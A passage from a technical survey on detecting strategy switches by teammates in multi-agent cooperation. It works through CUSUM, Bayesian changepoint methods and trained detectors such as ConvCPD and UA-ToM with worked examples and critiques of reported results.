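| Teammates change every | Fastap | Fastap without clustering | ODITS | LIAM | ESCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
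| Never | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.618 |
| 5 to 8 steps | 0.562 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.415 | 0.404 |
| 6 or 7 steps | 0.567 | 0.444 | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.556 |
| 3 to 6 steps | 0.518 | 0.366 | 0.444 | 0.388 | 0.502 |
| 2 to 9 steps | 0.484 | 0.222 | 0.416 | 0.401 | 0.514 |
| 3 steps | 0.384 | 0.246 | 0.342 | 0.362 | 0.271 |

Fastap and ODITS did about equally well with fixed teammates, but when teammates changed every 5 to 8 steps, Fastap lost 12% of its return and ODITS lost 45%. This difference is reliable, since the standard deviations in these two rows are at most 0.04. In the other rows, the standard deviations often exceed 0.1 and reach 0.31, which is larger than most of the gaps between methods, and Fastap and ESCP are nearly tied there. Fastap also did best in a predator-prey game, a navigation game and a StarCraft battle, with both fixed and changing teammates.

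Every method scored lower with changing teammates than with fixed ones, and a better update can recover only part of that loss. In the running example, an agent needs 10 steps on average to be 95% sure of a teammate's type, so if the teammate switched types every three steps, even an ideal observer would not identify its type before the next switch.

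## Detecting a change of strategy with statistical tests

An agent that steadily forgets old evidence can adapt to a switch without detecting it. An explicit detector signals that a switch has happened and gives its time. The agent then discards the evidence from before that time, rebuilds its belief from the later moves, and changes to the best response to the new type. Ravula and colleagues' agent does this in the hunting game, restarting ordinary Bayesian updating right after each detected switch.

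Between reports the agent can keep all its evidence, so its belief can rise past the 98.3% ceiling that fixed share imposed in the running example. This also helps an agent that plans slowly, because it has to replan only after a report. The agent's belief is somewhat too high, though, because the teammate may have switched a few steps ago and not yet made enough moves to trigger a report.

### CUSUM

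The best-known detector is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Page proposed in a 1954 paper on continuous inspection. It requires specifying the old type and a possible new one.

1. The agent starts a sum $S$ at zero.
2. After each move, it adds the logarithm of the move's probability under the new type divided by its probability under the old type.
3. If the sum has fallen below zero, the agent sets it back to zero.
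4. If the sum has reached a threshold $h$, the agent reports a switch.

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{\pi(a_t \mid H_t, \text{new})}{\pi(a_t \mid H_t, \text{old})}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Suppose the agent in the running example knows that its teammate has been playing North and watches for a switch to South. Each move south adds 0.847 to the sum and each move north subtracts the same amount, so counting net moves is simpler. A threshold of four net moves equals 3.39 on the logarithmic scale. The table shows the sum over ten moves.

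| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | N | S | N | N | S | S | N | S | S | S |
| Sum, in net moves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The agent reports a switch at step 10. The sum was last at zero after step 4, so the switch most likely happened between steps 4 and 5. If the agent restarts from a 50/50 prior and uses only steps 5 to 10, its belief in type South is 97%. This is too high, because the agent chose the starting point that makes the evidence for South look strongest.

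The third step keeps the sum from falling below zero. Without it, the sum would be the log-odds of South against North, and after a long spell of North it would respond to a switch as slowly as plain Bayesian updating does.

### Delay and false alarms

The average delay follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the sum rises at a given step, $q = 1 - p$, and $T_k$ the average number of steps the sum takes to get from $k$ to $k+1$. At zero, a move in the other direction changes nothing, so $T_0 = 1/p$. From any higher value, the sum either rises in one step or, with probability $q$, falls to $k-1$ and has to climb back:

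$$T_k = 1 + q\,(T_{k-1} + T_k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad T_k = \frac{1 + q\,T_{k-1}}{p}$$

After a switch to South, $p$ is 0.7, and adding up the $T_k$ gives the detection delay. If the teammate is still playing North, $p$ is 0.3, and the same total gives the average time until a false alarm.

| Rise in the sum | Steps after a switch ($p$ = 0.7) | Steps without a switch ($p$ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
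| 0 to 1 | 1.43 | 3.3 |
| 1 to 2 | 2.04 | 11.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 2.30 | 29.3 |
| 3 to 4 | 2.42 | 71.6 |
| **Total for a threshold of 4** | **8.2** | **115** |
| 4 to 5 | 2.46 | 170.4 |
| 5 to 6 | 2.48 | 401.0 |
| **Total for a threshold of 6** | **13.1** | **687** |

These delays assume that the sum is at zero when the teammate switches, which is the worst case. If the teammate has been playing North for a long time, the sum will sometimes already be above zero, and the average delay at a threshold of four is about 7.3 steps.

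*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the waiting time for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a false alarm can come well before the average time. The chance of one within 50 steps is about one in three with a threshold of four and about 6% with a threshold of six. After a false alarm, the agent swaps the two types' roles and watches for a switch back to North. Because the teammate never left North, an agent with a threshold of four corrects itself after another 8.2 steps on average, but it heads for the wrong prey until then. The better threshold depends on how much a late report and a false one would each harm the team.

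Raising the threshold by one net move adds about 2.5 steps to the delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by roughly 7/3. That is an instance of a general rule. If $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms and $D$ is the information per step after the switch, then for large $\gamma$

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

The sum climbs by $D$ per step on average, so it needs about $h/D$ steps to reach the threshold $h$. The time between false alarms grows in proportion to $e^h$, so $h$ grows with $\ln\gamma$. Going from a false alarm every 115 steps to one every 687 should therefore add $\ln(687/115)/0.339$, or 5.3 steps, to the delay, and the actual increase is 4.9 steps.

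The rule predicts increases in the delay better than it predicts the delay itself. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts to make things up, presents the rule as giving the shortest delay any detector can achieve. With $\gamma$ = 115, the rule gives 14.0 steps, but CUSUM takes 8.2 in the running example. CUSUM can be faster because the theorem holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

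In that limit, no detector does better than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of the problem in 1971. Lorden fixed the average time to a false alarm and looked for the detector with the shortest worst-case delay. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard at every threshold, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts. The proof assumes that the distributions before and after the change are both known.

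Detection is much slower when the types behave similarly. If each type in the running example moved toward its own prey with probability 0.55, a threshold of 14 net moves would produce a false alarm about every 718 steps. The average delay would be 98 steps, compared with 13 for the original types at nearly the same false-alarm rate.

With more than two candidates, the agent can keep one sum for each type the teammate might switch to and report a switch to the type whose sum reaches the threshold first. Nine sums can produce false alarms up to nine times as often as one. To compensate, the agent has to raise the threshold by about ln 9, which delays detection by roughly 6.5 steps if the sum for the new type grows by an average of 0.339 per step.

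CUSUM gives misleading reports when the teammate switches to a strategy outside the candidate set. Suppose a North teammate starts moving north or south with equal probability. The sum then has no tendency to rise or fall, but it still reaches four after 20 steps on average, and the agent reports a switch to South. About 20 steps later, it reports a switch back to North. Repeated reversals like these are therefore a sign that no candidate type fits.

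### Bayesian detection by run length

CUSUM gives a yes or no at each step, while a Bayesian detector gives a probability to every possible time of the last switch. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) does this by computing a probability for each possible run length, the number of observations since the last switch. Fearnhead and Liu independently arrived at the same calculation in 2007, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

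The designer must supply a hazard $H$, the probability of a switch at each step. The hazard can depend on the run length, but a constant is simplest. After each observation $x_t$, the method does the following.

1. For every possible run length $r$, it calculates the probability $\pi^{(r)}$ of the new observation, using only the last $r$ observations as evidence.
2. It lets each run grow by one:
$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi^{(r)}\,(1-H)$$
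3. It collects the probability that a new run begins with the next observation:
$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi^{(r)}\,H$$
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The table shows one update for the running example with a hazard of 0.02. Each type has a 50% chance at the start of a new run. The teammate has moved mostly north for a long time, then south twice, and now moves south again. The first row groups all the runs that began before the recent moves south, and nearly all of these runs point to type North.

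| Run length before | Probability | Chance of a move south | Product | Run length after | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.890 | 0.30 | 0.267 | Long | 0.787 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.64 | 0.038 | 3 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.58 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.053 |
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.029 |
| – | – | – | – | 0 | 0.020 |

A run of length 2 contains two moves south, so under that run length the probability of type South is 84% and the probability of another move south is 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.64. Multiplying each product by 0.98 and dividing by their sum, 0.333, gives the last column, except for the final entry, which is the hazard itself. The probability that a new run began with one of the recent moves south has risen from 9% to 19%.

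The probability of run length zero stays at 0.02 whatever the teammate does, because a run of length zero does not yet include any of the teammate's moves. An agent therefore cannot use this probability to detect a change of strategy and has to use the total probability of all short runs instead.

Weighting each run's belief by the run's probability gives the agent's overall belief in type North, which falls from 92% to 82%. Fixed share with $\alpha$ = 0.02 gives the same figures because both methods assume the same kind of teammate. When the candidate types are known, the run-length method therefore gives the same belief as fixed share, but it also dates the change, which requires storing a probability for every possible run length. Adams and MacKay keep this list short by dropping the least likely run lengths when their combined probability is below a limit such as 0.0001. The average computation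 per step then depends on how long runs typically last, not on the length of the whole task.

The method is more valuable when the agent has no list of types. It can estimate the teammate's probability of moving north separately for each run. With a uniform prior, after seven moves north and three south in a run, the probability that the next move is north is 8/12. Such an agent could recognise the wanderer as a new strategy, but it would need more moves than an agent that already had the wanderer on its list. Adams and MacKay used models of this kind on drilling measurements, stock returns and the dates of coal-mine explosions.

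### Bayesian detection by segments

The version of Fearnhead and Liu's method that Ravula and colleagues tested looks for the single most probable division of the whole history into segments, each produced by one type. Let $g(x)$ be the prior probability that a segment lasts $x$ steps, and let $L(j,t,\theta)$ be the probability that type $\theta$ gives to the moves after step $j$ up to step $t$. If a switch happens right after step $t$, the best explanation of everything up to then has the probability

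$$M_t = \max_{j<t,\;\theta}\; g(t-j)\; L(j,t,\theta)\; \Pr(\theta)\; M_j, \qquad M_0 = 1$$

For each possible start $j$ of the latest segment, the agent reuses the best explanation $M_j$ already found for the earlier moves. Because the current segment has not ended, the agent replaces $g(t-j)$ at the current step with the probability that a segment lasts at least $t-j$ steps. It then picks the best $j$ and $\theta$, moves back to step $j$, and repeats until it reaches the start of play. According to Ravula and colleagues, the computation at each step grows with the square of the number of steps so far.

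In the running example, the segment method amounts to CUSUM with a threshold set by the prior. With a constant hazard of 0.02 and an agent already sure of type North, adding a switch to South multiplies the probability of an explanation by 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.98, or 1/98. The best explanation therefore includes the switch only once the recent moves are more than 98 times as probable under South as under North. Since ln 98 is 4.58, which corresponds to 5.4 net moves, South needs a lead of six moves. The delay is again 13.1 steps, with a false alarm about every 687 steps. Unlike CUSUM, whose reports are final, the segment method can drop a switch from its explanation if later moves are evidence against it.

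### Why a teammate's moves need special treatment

Both Bayesian methods usually assume that the observations between two switches come from one fixed distribution. A teammate's actions rarely fit this assumption, because they depend on where the teammate is. Suppose a hunter's prey is five cells north and five cells east, and the hunter goes north five times and then east five times. The best single distribution, half north and half east, gives this sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. Two distributions, one always north and the other always east, give it a probability of 1. A detector that ignores position will therefore find strong evidence of a switch, although the hunter pursued the same prey throughout. Ravula and colleagues blame this assumption for the segment method's poor performance compared with their trained detector.

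The agent can avoid this problem by testing the type's predictions instead of the raw actions. At each step it looks up the probability $\pi(a_t \mid H_t, \theta)$ that each type gives to the move in the current situation. The CUSUM formula above already uses these probabilities. At the corner, the type that pursues this prey starts to predict moves east, so its likelihood stays as high as before. The teammate's actions can vary as long as its policy stays fixed between switches. DiGiovanni (2021) makes the same assumption when modeling a game against a player who switches policies.

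Even with this repair, a detector that watches only the teammate's moves cannot detect a switch to a new prey while the paths to the old and new prey coincide. The rule for the delay must therefore use the average information per step along the actual path, and the proof that CUSUM is optimal no longer applies without modification.

Another way to remove the effect of position is to run the detector on the errors of a network that predicts the teammate's next action. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* tested a run-length detector of this kind. It detected 58% of switches within three steps, compared with 86% for a trained detector.

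### Detection from a running prediction error

*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes OPS-DeMo, a detector for devices with little memory. It keeps one number for each candidate type, the running error, and stores no past observations. When the teammate takes action $a$ in state $s$, OPS-DeMo updates each type's running error as follows.

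1. It calculates the observed error, $1 - \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$.
2. It calculates the average error that a teammate of this type would make by chance, $e_f = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,\theta)\,(1 - \pi(a \mid s,\theta))$. It also calculates the average error of a teammate that chooses uniformly among the $n$ actions, $e_{nf} = (n-1)/n$, which stands in for any other policy.
3. It mixes the two into a decay, $d = \alpha e_f + (1-\alpha)e_{nf}$, where the strictness $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.
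4. It adds the observed error to the running error, subtracts the decay, and keeps the result between zero and a threshold.

If the running error of the currently assumed type reaches the threshold, the agent reports a switch. It then adopts the type with the lowest running error and halves that error so it does not switch again too readily.

Like CUSUM, this test has a floor and a threshold and stores a single number, so it needs less memory than methods that store a window of moves or a list of run lengths. The main difference from CUSUM is that it uses a linear error instead of the log-likelihood ratio. Subtracting each type's own expected error removes the bias toward overconfident types that the linear loss caused in PLASTIC's update. For example, the Always North type has an expected error of zero, so each move south by a North teammate counts heavily against that type.

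Subtracting the expected error creates a different weakness. A type that chooses uniformly has an observed error of $(n-1)/n$ whatever the teammate does, and its decay is the same number, so its running error stays at zero. An agent that adopts such a type will never drop it. Mridul and colleagues list policies with uniform action frequencies as a problem for future work.

The method also separates noisy types poorly. With a strictness of 0.95 in the running example, the decay for type North is 0.424, so a move north lowers the running error by 0.124 and a move south raises it by 0.276. After a switch to South, the error rises quickly, by 0.156 per step on average. While the teammate plays North, however, the error falls by only 0.004 per step on average, so it drifts almost at random and will often reach a moderate threshold by chance. Lowering the strictness to 0.8 increases the average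 fall to 0.016, which is still small compared with the individual changes.

Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in a 10×10 grid where two predators had to catch two prey within 40 steps. The teammate chased one of the prey and switched to the other every 100 steps. The ad hoc agent had a trained response to each of the two policies. Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, it earned an average reward of 90.0 per episode, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained with plain PPO against a switching teammate. The standard deviation was 18.8 for OPS-DeMo and 53.0 for the PPO agent, which sometimes failed to catch both prey in time. Accuracy in identifying the teammate's policy rose as the strictness increased from 0.8 to 0.99.

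This is good evidence that recognising the teammate's target and playing a matching response works better than using a single policy, but weaker evidence that the detector helps. A teammate that changes target every 100 steps keeps the same one throughout most 40-step episodes, and PPO had no way to track the teammate's policy. Mridul and colleagues did not compare their running error with CUSUM, fixed share or any other method of tracking a switch.

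### Detection from rewards

An agent that cannot observe the state or its teammate's actions well enough to calculate a likelihood can instead use Bayesian policy reuse to make inferences from its rewards. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) introduced the method for a single agent that faces an unlabelled task and has a library of policies for tasks it has solved before. Beforehand, the agent learns a performance model $P(U \mid \tau, \pi)$, the distribution of the reward $U$ that policy $\pi$ earns on task $\tau$. After each attempt, it updates its belief about the task by Bayes' rule, using the probability of the reward it received as the likelihood.

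Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, adapted this to games as BPR+, replacing tasks with an opponent's strategies. They kept every belief above a small minimum, which has much the same effect as fixed share and lets BPR+ follow a switch between known strategies without estimating when it happened.

BPR+ has an explicit test for an unknown strategy. If recent rewards have a low average probability under every known strategy, the agent concludes that the opponent is using a new one. It then explores for a number of rounds, models the opponent, calculates a best response and adds both the model and the response to its library. This works only if the opponent keeps to one strategy during those rounds. *Detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) later presented DriftER,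 which is guaranteed to detect a switch with high probability.

An agent that always plays its current best response may never see the rewards that would reveal a switch. For example, the learning teammate from the first section looks like a fixed b0 player until the agent tries a1. BPR+ therefore keeps exploring after it has found a good response. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues call this drift exploration.

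*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) considers an opponent that itself uses Bayesian policy reuse. Its method, Bayes-ToMoP, also keeps a belief about what the opponent believes, uses it to predict the opponent's next policy, and gives that prediction more weight when the method has been winning. If the method's win rate over a fixed number of recent episodes falls below a threshold, it classifies the opponent's strategy as new. Averaging over more episodes makes detection more accurate but slower. The table gives win rates in a simple soccer game.

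| Opponent | Basic policy reuse | Deep BPR+ | Bayes-ToMoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses Bayesian policy reuse itself | 49.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| Switches at random among fixed strategies | 99.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Alternates between these two behaviours | 66.3% | 78.9% | 98.5% |

Deep BPR+ is a neural-network version of BPR+ that also uses the opponent's past moves. For opponents that only switched among known strategies, updating from rewards was enough, and the extra reasoning slightly slowed detection. These opponents kept each strategy for 200 episodes, which left plenty of time to recognise it.

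### What carries over to teammates

The library of responses, the performance models, the floor on beliefs and the test for unknown strategies carry over to teammates unchanged. The win rate does not apply because a team has no opponent to beat, so the agent has to compare its reward with what it expected from a known partner instead. Bayes-ToMoP also needs to know the other player's reward, which it can infer in games of pure conflict. This requirement is easier to meet in a fully cooperative task, where both players receive the same reward.

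A reward usually contains less information than the actions behind it. In the payoff table of the first section, an agent that plays a1 earns 10 whether its teammate plays b0 or b2, so it cannot detect a switch between them from its reward, although the best responses to them are different. If the agent sees the state and both actions, a reward that depends only on them adds no information.

The agent also gathers evidence slowly when it gets only one total score per episode. Suppose a stored response earns an average of 100 points with one type of partner and 60 with another, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. A game that ends with 70 points multiplies the odds of the second type by 2.7, only slightly more than one move does in the running example. If the partner switches strategy halfway through a game, the switch affects only part of that game's total.

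*Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) makes this last point about people, who may change strategy several times in a long game. Its method, CBPR, applies policy reuse to Overcooked, with types such as "place onions in pot" and "deliver soup". CBPR still updates a belief from the total reward after each game. Within a game, it also keeps a queue of the partner's latest actions and the states in which they occurred, and calculates the probability of the queue under each type. It gives the belief from earlier games a weight of $\rho^t$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so the partner's recent actions soon outweigh it. When partners switched between scripted behaviours, within games or between them, CBPR outscored three agents with a single fixed policy in most cases.

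At every step, the published update multiplies the belief in each strategy by the probability of the whole queue under that strategy. Each move is therefore counted once for every step it stays in the queue, and with a queue of ten moves the belief becomes far more certain than the evidence justifies. An agent that used this belief only to pick a response could still do well, but one that waited until it was 95% sure of a strategy before taking an irreversible action would act too early.

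*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) shows that a change can be hard to detect from rewards alone. In its experiment, two agents learned a task in which one sees a goal colour and sends a message to the other, which must walk to the landmark of that colour. After 20,000 episodes of 25 steps, the researchers changed either the landmarks' colours or the reward. A standard statistical test then compared recent rewards with slightly older ones.

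| Input to the test | Alarms before the change | Delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward per episode | 0 to 0.3 | Missed in 4 of 6 runs |
| Average of the last 8 episodes | 298 to 300 | 52 to 104 |
| Size of recent changes in that average | 8 to 11 | 251 to 262 |

The short delays in the second row are not evidence of detection. About 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes is one every 67, so a detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would also raise one within about 67 episodes of a change, on average. The paper's own method, PPR, is in the third row. It raised a false alarm only about once in 2,000 episodes, so its delay of roughly 250 episodes suggests that it did detect the change, though each figure comes from only three runs. The agents were also still learning, so their rewards were less stable than a fully trained ad hoc agent's would be. Even so, 250 episodes is more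 than 6,000 steps, whereas CUSUM needs 8 to 13 steps in the running example because it uses every move.

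## Detecting a change of strategy with trained networks

A trained detector learns its rule from simulated episodes in which the researchers know exactly when the teammate switched strategy, whereas a designer writes the rules for CUSUM and the Bayesian detectors in advance. In two studies, one of the hunting game and one of two robot arms that share a workspace, a trained detector beat a Bayesian one, though the comparisons were probably not fair.

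### ConvCPD: reading likelihoods like an image

Ravula and colleagues built ConvCPD (convolutional change point detection) for the hunting game. At each step, the ad hoc agent calculates the probability of its teammate's latest move under every type, as it does for Bayes' rule. ConvCPD arranges these likelihoods for the most recent steps in a grid, with one row per type and one column per step. Here is the grid for the running example, with a window of ten steps.

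| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | N | N | S | N | N | S | S | N | S | S |
| Type North | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Type South | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The high values lie mostly in the top row until step 5 and mostly in the bottom row afterwards. If the types behaved very differently, the high values would all lie in one row until the teammate switched, and in another row afterwards. A convolutional network, often used to recognise images, is trained to detect this change.

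1. Forty small filters, each covering three types by three steps, slide over the grid and respond to local patterns.
2. A pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each 2×2 block.
3. Four fully connected layers combine the responses into one score per class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

One class means "no switch", and each of the others stands for a switch from one particular type to another. With $K$ types there are $K(K-1)+1$ classes, which is 3 in the running example, 31 for six types and 91 for ten.

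The grid holds likelihoods rather than raw moves, so a hunter that turns a corner on the way to the same prey keeps its high values in the same row. The image analogy is weaker for the rows than for the columns, because neighbouring columns are consecutive steps but the order of the types is arbitrary. A filter that spans three neighbouring rows therefore covers only some pairs of types, and the fully connected layers have to compare the other pairs.

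The agent runs the network on the latest window at every step. If the most probable class is a switch, the agent assumes the switch happened in the middle of the window, resets its belief, and immediately rebuilds it from the moves after that point. It therefore detects a switch half a window late, or ten steps late with a window of 20.

ConvCPD's delay is fixed, but CUSUM would detect a clear switch sooner than an ambiguous one. Suppose the old and new prey always require different moves in the hunting game, and the agent keeps one sum for each of the five other prey. With a threshold of four net moves toward the new prey, CUSUM would take about 8 steps on average to detect the switch and would raise a false alarm at most about once every 540 steps.

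### What the training examples teach about switches

Ravula and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated grids, each with either one switch in the middle or none. The 31 classes were equally common, with about 320 examples each. A classifier trained this way learns what each class looks like and how common it is. In training, 30 grids in 31 contained a switch, but a switch at any particular step of a game is rare.

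The grid above shows how much this can matter. The probability of the moves in a window, given a switch from type $i$ to type $j$ in the middle, is

$$\Pr(\text{moves} \mid i \to j) = \prod_{\tau \,\le\, \text{middle}} \pi(a_\tau \mid H_\tau, i) \prod_{\tau \,>\, \text{middle}} \pi(a_\tau \mid H_\tau, j)$$

For "no switch", the agent multiplies all the values in each row and averages the products over the types. The last two columns of the next table give the results of applying Bayes' rule under two assumptions about how common the classes are.

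| Class | Probability of the ten moves | Belief if all classes are equally common | Belief if 1 window in 100 has a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.00041 | 7% | 94% |
| North to South | 0.00519 | 92% | 6% |
| South to North | 0.00003 | 1% | less than 0.1% |

A network that had learned perfectly from equally common classes would output a 92% probability of a switch here. If switches are as rare as in the last column, nearly all such detections would be false. The designer can correct this without retraining by multiplying each output by the ratio of the class's real frequency to its training frequency, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

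Another problem is that prey lying in the same direction can lead to false reports of a switch. If two types predict identical moves throughout the window and the other four fit badly, a switch between the two explains the moves as well as no switch does. The likelihood of "no switch" is averaged over all six types, which reduces its probability to a third of that for either switch. If the classes are equally common, the best guess is then a switch, even though none happened. The two prey require the same moves for now, but after the report the agent discards older evidence that might have helped distinguish them.

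### Results in the hunting game

Ravula and colleagues used a game with six prey and averaged their results over 150 trials. They compared four window lengths with an agent that knew the teammate's type at every step, a Bayesian segment detector, and an agent that used ordinary Bayesian updating and ignored possible switches. The last two columns of the table compare the time each team needed with the time needed by the agent that ignored switches.

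| Window | Accuracy | Mean squared error of the switch time | Teammate switches | Teammate never switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 88% | 1.2 | Faster | About the same |
| 16 steps | 72% | 2.4 | No slower | About the same |
| 14 steps | 53% | 3.5 | Slower | Slower |
| 10 steps | 22% | 4.2 | Slower | Slower |

A random guess among 31 classes would be right 3% of the time, so even the shortest window contained some information. A correct answer requires identifying both the old type and the new one. If the two are equally hard to identify and their errors are independent, 22% accuracy means identifying each type 47% of the time, and 88% means identifying each 94% of the time. A ten-step window has only five moves on each side of the switch, and in many situations several of the six types would make the same move.

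Detection with windows of 14 or 10 steps was worse than no detection at all. A wrong report makes the agent discard good evidence and start again from a few moves, and the network can make this mistake at every step. The Bayesian detector did worst when the teammate switched, and it also slowed the team when the teammate never switched.

The result for fixed teammates is valuable because an ad hoc agent does not know in advance whether its teammate will switch strategies. Ravula and colleagues conclude that ConvCPD improves performance even without switches, but their results show only that it does not reduce performance when used with the 20-step window.

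The best window was the longest one tried, so longer windows might have been better, until the extra delay outweighed the extra accuracy. The paper doesn't report the size of the grid or how often switches occur, which would show how long ten steps is in this game.

The experimental conditions also favoured the method. The agent saw everything, had only one teammate and knew the exact probabilities of all six types, which were the same in training and testing. If the types were learned from records, the likelihoods in the grid would contain errors, and nobody has tested how these would affect the network. Adding a type changes the number of rows and classes, so the designer has to train a new network.

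### UA-ToM: a detector for robot arms

*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* uses a simulated workspace of 60 by 40 centimetres instead of a grid. Two robot arms reach for the same objects. One arm picks up an object and puts it somewhere else. The other is a scripted partner that behaves as one of four types. A Helper gives way and brings the object closer, a Competitor races to grasp it, a Blocker moves between the first arm and its target, and a Passive partner barely moves. The partner switches type once, between steps 30 and 100 of a 200-step episode. Each step lasts 50 milliseconds.

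The detector, UA-ToM, adds about a million parameters to a large pretrained robot controller, whose own weights stay fixed. It receives the controller's summary of 48 measurements, such as joint positions and the distance between the two grippers, and combines four signals without calculating likelihoods.

- A memory, which a selective state-space model updates at every step. This is a kind of recurrent network, and the best-known example is Mamba.
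- An attention mechanism that looks back at recent steps, in case the memory is out of date.
- The difference between the partner's actual movement and the movement that UA-ToM predicted.
- The similarity between the memory and a stored average for each of the four types.

From these, UA-ToM outputs the partner's type, the probability that a switch has just happened, and a prediction of the partner's next movement. The researchers trained all three outputs together on labelled episodes:

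$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{movement}} + L_{\text{type}} + 2\,L_{\text{switch}}$$

The switch term has double weight because switches are rare. Training took about seven minutes on one graphics processor.

They compared UA-ToM with nine other methods over 1,200 episodes, divided among five random seeds. Mamba, the transformer and the GRU are general-purpose sequence networks. LIAM is the encoder described in an earlier section, and BOCPD is the run-length detector of Adams and MacKay. BToM infers the partner's goal by assuming the partner acts roughly rationally, and tracks 100 guesses at a time. The remaining three methods are controls. A "collision" here means that the grippers came within 10 centimetres of each other.

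| Method | Switches detected within 3 steps | Average delay in steps | Collisions after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the partner's type | 86.1% | 9.4 | 1.10 |
| UA-ToM | 85.7% | 9.9 | 1.01 |
| Mamba | 85.0% | 10.6 | 1.11 |
| Transformer | 82.5% | 10.5 | 1.29 |
| LIAM | 62.4% | 11.0 | 0.99 |
| BOCPD | 58.1% | 11.9 | 1.06 |
| GRU | 33.2% | 12.4 | 1.15 |
| BToM | 30.4% | 12.5 | 1.20 |
| Knows the time of the switch | – | 1.0 | 1.07 |
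| No detection | – | 86.2 | 2.34 |

### How to read the detection rates

Every method detected all switches within five steps, so the methods differed only under the stricter limit of three steps. An arm that reacts two steps later loses a tenth of a second, which can matter at close range.

The perfect scores at five steps cannot be right if they describe the same detections as the delays, because a detector that always responds within five steps cannot have an average delay of ten. The researchers also report that the slowest quarter of the GRU's detections took six steps or more. UA-ToM's typical delay was only two steps, so its average of 9.9 must come from a minority of very late detections or misses. If these are the 14.3% of switches that it failed to detect within three steps, they took about 50 to 70 steps on average. For safety, these late cases matter more than the difference between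 a delay of two steps and one of four.

UA-ToM led Mamba by 0.7 percentage points, but its detection rate varied from 83.0% to 89.2% across the five seeds, and Mamba did better in two of them. The experiment therefore does not show that the extra signals helped with the robot arms. UA-ToM was also slightly less consistent than Mamba and the transformer, although the researchers call it the most consistent method without privileged information. They measure consistency by dividing the worst seed's rate by the best seed's, which gives 0.93 for UA-ToM, 0.94 for Mamba and 0.95 for the transformer.

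The transformer scored three points lower than UA-ToM but took about 1 millisecond per step instead of 7.4. Both times are well within the 50 milliseconds available, so the difference in speed would matter mainly on a robot with a slower processor.

The study gives no false-alarm rate, so its detection rate is hard to interpret. The three-step limit also applies in both directions, so an alarm up to three steps before the switch counts as a success even though it cannot be a response to the switch. A detector that raised an alarm every seven steps would therefore score 100%. A detector with a short delay can also raise many unnecessary alarms. The fastest one that Saberi Khomami and Vassileva tested raised nearly 300 repeated alarms after the change, in addition to its false alarms before it.

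UA-ToM's F1 score of 0.558, on robot-arm episodes in which the arm did not respond to the detector, is an indirect sign of its false alarms. F1 combines the share of switches found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. A score of 0.558 could mean that UA-ToM found every switch but about six in ten of its alarms were false, that all its alarms were correct but it missed about six switches in ten, or something in between. Either kind of error would be a serious weakness. The figure comes from a single seed, and the researchers do not state how close an alarm had to be to a switch to count as correct.

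### Whether detection prevented collisions

With detection, collisions after the switch fell by 52%, from 2.34 per episode to an average of 1.11 across the methods. This is the study's strongest evidence for detection, since all nine methods with detection or privileged information had far fewer collisions than the one with neither.

However, better detectors did not prevent more collisions. LIAM had the fewest collisions, 0.99, although it detected only 62% of switches within three steps. BToM detected half as many switches as LIAM and had 1.20 collisions, and the control that knew the exact time of the switch had 1.07. Standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.24 to 0.73, so these differences are within the noise. In this task, noticing a switch at all seems to have mattered much more than noticing it two steps earlier.

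A longer test, with 300-step episodes and ten seeds, weakens even that conclusion. The researchers also measured how long the grippers stayed within 15 centimetres of each other after the switch.

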